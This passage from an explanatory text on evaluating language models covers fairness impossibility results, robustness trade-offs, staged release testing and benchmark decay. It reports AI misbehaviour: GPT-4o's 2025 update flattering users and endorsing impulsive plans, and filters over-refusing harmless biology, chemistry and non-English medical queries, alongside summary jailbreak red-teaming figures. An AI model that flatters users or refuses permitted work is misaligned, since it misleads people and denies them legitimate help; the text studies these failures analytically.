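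*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the score's developer, replied that a high rating was right about equally often in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so with equal predictive values the error rates had to differ. The difference in reoffending rates explains only part of the gap. If the score had also missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. The actual ratio was higher because the score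 missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when outcome rates differ between groups, any two of the three fairness definitions from the sepsis example can hold together only in degenerate cases. The paper applies each definition to the whole range of scores instead of a single alert threshold.

| Pair of definitions | Scores that satisfy both |
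|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
| Equalized odds and calibration within groups | Only perfect scores |
| Demographic parity and calibration within groups | None |

The first and last rows follow from arithmetic. For the first row, suppose a model flags 70% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it in both groups. It then flags 45% of the group with the 50% outcome rate and 35% of the group with the 30% rate. These shares can match only if the model flags people with and without the outcome equally often. For the last row, a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's outcome rate, here 50% and 30%, so the scores can't have the same distribution in both groups.

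Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of such criteria is enough to certify a model as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a model can meet every criterion on the list and still violate one that isn't on it, even when the groups have equal outcome rates. The remaining difference may well be harmless, so the theorem is a better argument for choosing criteria carefully than for adding more.

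*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches the fairness measure to the decision. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold.

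### Exceptions to the impossibility

The conflict disappears if the groups have equal outcome rates or the model is perfect, and it shrinks as either condition gets closer. With the earlier outcome rates of 50% and 30%, a model that has a PPV of 95% and misses 5% of cases has false positive rates of 5% and 2%. The conflict also shrinks when outcomes are rare. If the model has the original PPV of 60% and misses 30% of cases, outcome rates of 10% and 8% give false positive rates of 5.2% and 4.1%, a gap that few hospitals would worry about.

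Risk scores can also be calibrated while the alerts based on them have equal error rates across groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict by requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the alerts. If the outcome is more common in one group than another, the alerts' positive predictive values must still differ.

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and may accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 points. For example, the following rates satisfy the identity with no gap above 10 points.

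| | Outcome rate 50% | Outcome rate 30% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| False negative rate | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 35% | 26% | 9 points |

Bell and colleagues found models that approximately met several criteria on five real datasets. But a tolerance of 10 points is generous for missed sepsis. If the team allowed only 5 points for the first two rows and kept the same averages, the false positive rates would still differ by about 17.5 points. A team can do this calculation before training a model, because the only inputs are the outcome rates, a rough estimate of the model's accuracy and the gaps the team would accept.

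### Robustness against accuracy

The early argument that robustness conflicts with accuracy was also mathematical. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) constructed a task with two possible labels. One feature of each input matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse that average while barely changing the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs gets at most 19% right under attack. A model that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack. More training data can't remove the conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

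Accuracy and robustness may not have to conflict on real tasks. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images with different labels in four standard datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, even the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as a typical attack can move an image. They proved that such data allow a model that is both accurate and robust, and attributed the observed conflict to training methods. However, proving that such a model exists is much easier than finding a way to train it.

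Developers usually make models robust through adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. This can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and studies differ on whether more data helps. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found in a simple simulated problem that the loss of accuracy shrank as training data grew. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proved that a method using extra unlabelled data removes the loss in linear regression, but left open whether enough such data would remove it elsewhere. In earlier image experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when data were scarce but reduced it when they were plentiful.

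The performance lost by making models robust has shrunk since then but remains large. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image models from a public leaderboard, the newest from 2024, with ordinary models. These are the most robust models on three benchmarks, tested against attacks that change each pixel by at most 2% or 3% of its range.

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model |
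|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |

The last column overstates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the average robust model's ordinary accuracy rose from 63% in 2019 to 77% in 2024, which narrowed the gap with the best ordinary model from 25 points to 14.

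Accuracy under attack may also have a ceiling. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with larger models and more data. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks alter an image so much that it no longer shows the original object. For language models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models aren't consistently more robust.

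The pharmacy can't use any of these figures to predict how much accuracy it would lose by handling misspelled drug names better, because a typo is very different from a small change to every pixel. It can still follow Bunzel's general advice to report a robust model's accuracy next to that of a comparable model without the defence. The team can learn little from an accuracy of 84% until it knows whether the undefended model scored 86% or 94%.

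### Who gains from robustness

An average gain in robustness may also be uneven across groups. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the robust model ignores the weak clues and relies on the strong one. Suppose most patients with sepsis have a high fever, but sepsis in older patients shows up as small changes in several readings. A sepsis model trained to ignore small changes would then miss more of the older patients' cases.

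Bunzel's results are consistent with this, though only indirectly. The matched loss of accuracy was more than twice as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size but fewer, broader categories, so robustness seems to reduce accuracy more where the distinctions are finer. The benchmark gives averages over whole datasets, so it can't show whether particular groups of people lose out. The hospital would have to run its robustness tests separately for each subgroup, before and after the change. If accuracy with a missing blood test rises from 70% to 80% for patients under 75 but stays at 70% for older ones, the average improves and a 10-point gap opens between the two groups.

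### Fairness against accuracy

Studies disagree sharply about how much performance models lose when they are made fairer. In 2021, Rodolfa and colleagues reported a negligible loss in four public-policy problems. According to Bell and colleagues, the method Rodolfa's team used selected models that found similar shares of the people in need in each group, without lowering the positive predictive value. Narla set separate thresholds for each group to aim for demographic parity, and found accuracy losses from about zero to 15.9 points. The largest loss was on data about which law students pass the bar exam. Three models there narrowed the gap between racial groups by 96% to 97%, but lost 15.9, 14.8 and 1.0 points.

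Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. A perfect model for two equally large groups with outcome rates of 50% and 30% could be changed to reach demographic parity by flagging 40% of each. It would then wrongly clear a tenth of the first group and wrongly flag a tenth of the second, so its accuracy would drop from 100% to 90%. Any other shared rate between 30% and 50% would lower accuracy by the same 10 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the related point that correcting a gap that arises from a legitimate feature, such as education level in hiring, can make the selection less useful.

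Equalizing the true positive rate can leave the number of cases caught and the number of alerts unchanged. The sepsis score caught 51 of 60 cases among men and 29 of 40 among women, with 170 alerts in all. Suppose the hospital stops flagging the ten flagged men with the lowest scores, three of whom have sepsis, and instead flags the ten women just below the threshold, three of whom also have it. The true positive rate is now 80% for both sexes, and the score still catches 80 cases with 170 alerts, because people near the threshold have similar risks. But the false positive rates, which were equal before, now differ by about 3 points.

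Rodolfa and colleagues suggested a similar explanation. Many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people, so the outcome depends on who is at the top of the list, and swapping a few people near the cut-off changes little. Bell and colleagues found that having fewer places often left more models that met their fairness criteria.

Part of the accuracy loss in Narla comes from how the models were compared. The original models used a standard threshold, while the adjusted models used thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people with the outcome and on people without it. Changing the threshold in this way can lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint, and Narla did not test this effect separately. A team that wants to measure how much a fairness constraint lowers accuracy should choose thresholds for the same objective with and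 without the constraint.

### Safety against usefulness

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen what users send to Claude and what it replies, are a well-documented example of the trade-off between blocking jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, summarises Anthropic's figures for the first version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

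A later version of the classifiers adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes it as more robust than the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Better engineering improved safety, usefulness and cost together, so most of this conflict is a pattern in current methods rather than a necessary trade-off.

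Rates can still be high for particular users when the average is low. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first filter on chemistry questions, *HealMed* (2026) asked four models medical questions in nine languages, and *RefusalBench* (2026) used prompts from biological research.

| Harmless requests | System | Share refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A month of ordinary traffic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the later filter | 0.05% |
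| Medical questions | Four models from *HealMed* | 0% to 0.44% |
| Easier chemistry questions | First filter | 1.5% |
| Harder chemistry questions | First filter | 26% |
| Biology prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% |
| Biology prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% |

The biology figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, but they are compatible with a tiny overall refusal rate. If biologists sent one in every 2,000 harmless queries, and the system refused all of theirs and no others, the overall rate would be 0.05%.

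Over-refusal can also be a fairness problem. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused none of *HealMed*'s English questions but 1.5% of those in Swahili and 2% of those in Zulu. That is only six and eight refusals out of 400 answers per language, but they make up nearly all of the model's 16 or so refusals in nine languages.

For any one filter, the conflict is unavoidable, because lowering the threshold blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's hacking ability, and accepted that the filter would block some harmless uses. Requests blocked on its predecessor, Fable 5, went to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 outside testers saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of benchmarks. The commentary *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*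 argues that users should compare this with having Opus for every request, because there would have been no public release without the filter.

### Competition for money, time and data

Computing costs can lead developers to choose weaker safeguards that use less compute. *Exstill* describes cascades, in which a filter that uses little compute reads everything and a stronger one reads only what the first has flagged. If each filter independently catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees, the pair catches about 90%, and the stronger filter never sees the requests the first one misses.

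Human labels are also scarce. If the pharmacy moves half of its 200 weekly checks to conversations about sedatives and strong painkillers, it will find more dangerous doses, but the standard error of its overall error rate will rise from 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Speed also conflicts with quality, and privacy rules can slow the diagnosis of faults, as they did with Claude in 2025.

### Weights, floors and Pareto frontiers

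Suppose the pharmacy has to choose between two models for its assistant and has set a minimum acceptable score for each of the five goals.

| Goal | Measure | Floor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Correct answers | 82% | 92% | 86% |
| Robustness | Questions answered correctly in all five wordings | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Reliability | Questions answered correctly on all ten tries | 70% | 82% | 76% |
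| Fairness | Correct answers in the worse-served language | 80% | 84% | 83% |
| Safety | Risky requests handled safely | 99% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Average | | | 86.8% | 83.9% |

Model A has a higher average score than Model B and does better on four of the five goals. But it mishandles 4% of risky requests, compared with 0.5% for Model B and the maximum allowed rate of 1%.

A weighted score multiplies each result by a weight for the importance of its goal, then adds up the products. With the other four goals weighted equally, safety would need more than 56% of the total weight for Model B to score higher. Few teams would choose such a weight in advance. Safety needs so much weight because 96% and 99.5% are close together on a percentage scale, even though the model with 96% fails eight times as often. Weights also let a gain on one goal make up for a loss on any other, so enough correct answers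 about delivery dates can offset an answer that gives a lethal dose.

Floors prevent that, but they need a rule for handling uncertainty in test results. If the safety test had 1,000 risky requests, Model B failed five, and its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, which would breach the floor too. With ten failures in 2,000 requests, the upper limit would be 0.9%, and the pharmacy could be reasonably confident that Model B passes. Floors also rule out models that narrowly miss them, and a model gains nothing by exceeding them.

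For fairness, setting a minimum performance level for the worse-served group is safer than only limiting the gap between groups, because a team can meet that limit by giving the better-served group worse answers. The pharmacy may want both requirements, since two languages can meet the minimum and still differ widely.

A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Models A and B are both on it. A third model with scores of 85%, 74%, 75%, 82% and 99.2% would not be, because Model B beats it on all five, so the pharmacy could drop it without discussing weights. Plotting the frontier also shows how much one goal suffers when another improves, such as how many more harmless questions a filter blocks for each extra dangerous one it stops. Bunzel keeps ordinary and robust accuracy separate for a similar reason, arguing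 that any single score would hide information. But the frontier doesn't show which of the candidates on it to choose, and with five goals and only a few models, most of them may be on it.

The three methods work best in sequence. The pharmacy should first reject any model that falls below a floor, then drop any that another model beats on every goal, and use weights only to choose among the rest. It should set the floors before it sees the results, since a team that already likes Model A will find it easy to argue that 96% is safe enough.

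## How should an update be tested before everyone gets it?

Suppose the old version of the pharmacy's language model answers 850 of a fixed set of 1,000 questions correctly, and the new version answers 870. The update could have corrected 20 wrong answers and introduced no new errors, or corrected 60 wrong answers and introduced 40 new errors. In the second case, customers who ask any of those 40 questions will get a wrong answer where they used to get a right one. A careful team therefore releases an update in stages and can stop at any of them.

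| Step | What the team does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the suite | Runs both versions on the same fixed items | Which answers got better or worse | Anything the items don't cover |
| Shadow test | Runs the new version on live traffic without showing its outputs | Failures on current inputs, slow responses | How people react to the outputs |
| Canary release | Gives the new version to a small share of users first | Crashes and other frequent faults in the real product | Rare harms and slow effects |
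| A/B test | Assigns users to the two versions at random and compares outcomes | Changes in what users do and prefer | Harms that users don't notice, or enjoy |
| Full release | Gives everyone the new version | Rare faults and unusual uses | Causes, because nobody still has the old version |
| Rollback | Returns everyone to the old version | Whether the fault came with the update | Faults that the old version shares |

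### Negative flips

The 40 new failures are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of items, which gives a negative flip rate of 4%. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide it by the number of items that the old version got right, which gives 4.7%. Sheng and Lu measured their rate for several updates of small open-weight models. These are some of their results for the change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

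| Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Right before the update | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| MBPP (short programs) | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |

The last row is less alarming than it looks because the models had to pick an option without any written reasoning, and the flips were concentrated on questions where the old model was unsure. Many of the 365 were probably lucky guesses. Rerunning the old version shows how many flips come from randomness alone.

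*MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of language model updates, found more negative flips when the overall gain was small, but this pattern isn't dependable. In Sheng and Lu's study, the update with the smallest gain on GSM8K also had the lowest flip rate on it.

A paired test shows whether losses outnumber gains, but someone still has to read the losses. An update that fixes 60 errors may be acceptable if it adds 40 about delivery dates, but not if it adds four about sedative doses. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three examples that used signals comparing the two versions, only one showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

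### The largest acceptable loss

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to approve an update, because a small test seldom finds a decline and so nearly everything passes. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept, before it sees any results. The update passes only if the data rule out a bigger loss:

new score − old score − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

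The multiplier 1.645 limits the chance of approving an update that is worse by the full margin to 5%. Suppose the new version gains 50 of the 1,000 questions and loses 50. The difference is zero and its standard error is 1.0 point, so the data rule out a loss of more than 1.6 points and the update passes with a margin of 2. With the same flip rate on only 150 questions, the data rule out only losses above 4.2 points, and the update fails. For an 80% chance of passing when the versions are equally good, the team needs:

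n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × share of items that flip / margin²

The pharmacy might choose these margins. The flip shares are assumptions that it would replace with its own figures.

| Dimension | Measure | Margin | Items that flip | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Correct answers | 2 points | 10% | 1,500 |
| Robustness | Questions answered correctly in all five wordings | 3 points | 15% | 1,000 |
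| Reliability | Questions answered correctly on all ten tries | 3 points | 15% | 1,000 |
| Fairness | Correct answers in Spanish | 2 points | 10% | 1,500 |
| Safety | Risky requests handled safely | 0.5 points | 1% | 2,500 |

The reliability row alone requires 10,000 answers from each version. If an update that is as good as the current version has an 80% chance of passing each of the five tests, and the tests are independent, it would pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% requires nearly twice as many items in every row.

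Margins can also let quality slip. If 0.5% of risky requests go wrong now, a safety margin of 0.5 points allows that rate to double, so the pharmacy also needs its safety floor. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points could all pass with a margin of 2 points and together lose 7.5. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version, as well as with the latest one, prevents this. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends a second test for any statistically significant decline, in case the margin is too wide. With a margin of 5 points and an estimated loss of 2 to 4 points, an update would pass the non-inferiority test, but the second test would flag it.

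### Live traffic

In a shadow test, the server copies each request to the new version and discards that version's reply. The copied request must not trigger real actions, because if both versions can issue refunds, the customer may get two. With a chat assistant, the test is realistic for only one reply at a time, because the customer's second message responds to the old version's answer. Deployment simulation has the same limit when it replays past conversations.

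A canary release gives an update to a small share of real users while the rest keep the old version. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide for engineers, gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. If it serves 5% of traffic, the total error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be missed when monitoring the whole service. The team therefore has to compare the canary's results directly with those of the old version. Google also advises running one canary at a time and judging it on no more than about a dozen measures.

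A small canary can take weeks to reveal a rare harm. If the pharmacy sends out 10,000 answers a week, a 5% canary covers 500 of them. If 3 in every 10,000 answers give a dangerous dose, even a pharmacist who read all 500 each week would find one only about every seven weeks.

An A/B test uses a similar split for longer, with more users, to measure whether the update leaves people better off. The pharmacy should randomly assign each customer to one version, rather than assigning each message separately. Otherwise, one version's answer can affect the next question the other version gets.

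Rollback is fastest when the old version is still running. Some teams keep two full installations and switch traffic between them, which takes twice the resources. Going back also creates negative flips. In the pharmacy's case, it would undo the 60 repairs, or 6.9% of the questions that the new version gets right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same pattern in models that judge search results, where reverting a successful upgrade can break more answers than the upgrade did.

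### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI took most of these steps with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and still had to withdraw it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the sycophancy.

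The offline tests generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers narrowed many candidates down to a handful and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch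 mostly concerned malicious users, but a model can flatter any user. Managers gave more weight to the good test results than to a few people's unease.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints came right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a quick fix. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

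The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. It restored a version from late March, one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test of HH against its predecessor could measure only the sycophancy HH had added.

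OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to let behavioural issues, such as deception or personality problems, block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

A longer A/B test might not have helped, because the measures were misleading. People may return daily because a chatbot is useful or because it flatters them. In a study that OpenAI ran with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove heavy use harmed them, but it makes daily use a doubtful sign of success.

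### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, got worse in the spring of 2026 while the underlying model stayed the same. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
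| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug cleared it again on every later turn |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 at the end | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Coding quality fell |

Lowering the default effort setting was a misjudged trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company told users about the change. Most users kept the new default, but many complained, and Anthropic eventually accepted that users would rather wait for better results.

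The caching bug made the agent forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had its reasons for earlier steps. The change had passed code reviews by people and software, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The length instruction passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the drop is less likely to be due to chance.

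The two companies needed to broaden their tests in different ways. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic measured coding quality, but on too few kinds of task and without the long pause that triggered the bug. A team can add a sycophancy test once it has thought of the problem, but it is harder to think of testing a session that has been idle for an hour. A shadow test or canary on real sessions would include such pauses without anyone having to anticipate them.

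User feedback also played different parts in the two cases. At OpenAI, thumbs-up ratings and A/B preferences helped cause the fault and then hid it, while written complaints exposed it within two days. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find and fix its problems, but complaints had been arriving since early March, and at first it couldn't tell them from the usual variation. The overlapping changes made the symptoms inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who found that the agent increasingly edited code before studying it. The symptoms match Anthropic's explanation, though that doesn't confirm all of the audit's claims.

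If Anthropic had given each change to a small random group of users first, it could have compared that group's complaints with everyone else's. It has since promised to use gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might reduce quality, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's instructions, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

### Customers who don't control the model

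The pharmacy rents its model, so the provider decides when the model changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to this problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
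| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical commentary, objected that many readers had confused what a model can do (its capability) with what it does when given a particular prompt (its behaviour). The first version of the study it discussed had tested the models only on prime numbers. When the critics tried composite numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so neither was checking whether the number was prime.

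The figures in the table come from a revised version with equal numbers of primes and composites, and they still show the drop. This doesn't settle the dispute. The critics had left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in that range. A model that answers "prime" unless it finds a small factor would therefore do well on the revised test.

The code results support the critics more clearly. The June version wrote better programs but put formatting marks around them, so they no longer ran unless the marks were removed. This was a small nuisance for a person copying the code, but it would have broken software that ran the output directly. The critics agreed that such changes are a serious problem for anyone building a product on the model.

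Customers can protect themselves by version pinning, which means requesting a fixed version by its full name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts the alias "gpt-4o", which can switch to a newer model without notice, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which stays the same. Pinning wouldn't have prevented the server faults that affected Claude in 2025, and it works only while the provider keeps the old version available, which in 2023 was only a few months at OpenAI. The pharmacy should start testing the successor while the pinned version is still available, because afterwards it can't run the two side by side.

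Testing an update requires a dedicated regression suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen set of important cases and past failures, which runs whenever the model, prompt templates, search ranking or document collection changes. The suite checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks and bias, without requiring answers to be worded identically. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds a separate threshold for each kind of risk. For a coding assistant, these might be a 95% pass rate on database code, correctly formatted data every time and no security violations. Missing any threshold blocks the update until someone has reviewed it.

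Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models. Database and login code held up well between versions, but formatted output often changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers take this as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could explain it equally well. So few runs also can't show that outputs pass every time, since a 2.4% failure rate would still be plausible even after 125 perfect outputs (25 prompts, five runs each).

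Updates are most likely to break requirements that the prompt doesn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) followed updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. It dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. If the pharmacy relies on its assistant to mention the customer support number, it should put that in the instructions and add a test for it.

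## Why do test suites go out of date?

A team that keeps its test questions unchanged can compare model versions fairly, but the questions become less useful over time. Models improve until the questions are too easy, answers get into training data, correct answers become outdated, and customers start asking about other things. Some of these changes raise the score and others lower it, so a suite can be badly out of date while its score looks normal.

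### Saturation

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish one version from another. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, became saturated within 14 months of its launch in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%. The model also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

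By then the test had 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 right answers. In the exact paired test described earlier, a new version with no losses needs at least five gains to show an improvement, because four coin tosses all come up heads 6.3% of the time and five do 3.1% of the time. Once a version solves 37 of the 41 problems, a later version can gain at most four, so the test can't show that it is better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 problems. GPT-6 Astra's lead of almost 10 points therefore comes from only four problems, which is too few to rule out chance.

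A saturated test can still detect a decline. If the pharmacy's assistant answers 490 of the suite's 500 questions correctly, its score can still drop after a bad update, so the suite remains useful for checking updates. But if all the questions are easy, a version that has become worse only on hard ones will pass.

A test that is too hard also does a poor job of separating model versions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes Epoch AI's next benchmark, a set of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero.

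### Faulty items

The scores of 5% and 97.6% come from different versions of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The revision can't explain much of the rise, since three right answers would still be only about 10% of the 31 problems that needed no repair.

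Such errors are easy to miss while models fail most of a test, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks like a hard question. Suppose ten of the pharmacy's 500 questions have wrong reference answers, perhaps because a leaflet has changed. If the assistant gets 85% of the other 490 right, it has about 74 real failures, and the faulty questions make up 12% of all apparent failures. If it gets 98% right, it has about ten real failures, and the faulty questions make up about half.

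Faulty items can also stop scores from rising even when models improve. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

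| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't require, such as a function with a particular name | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

The 59.4% covers only tasks that were difficult for o3, so it overstates the share of faulty tasks in the whole set. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach honestly.

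### Leakage

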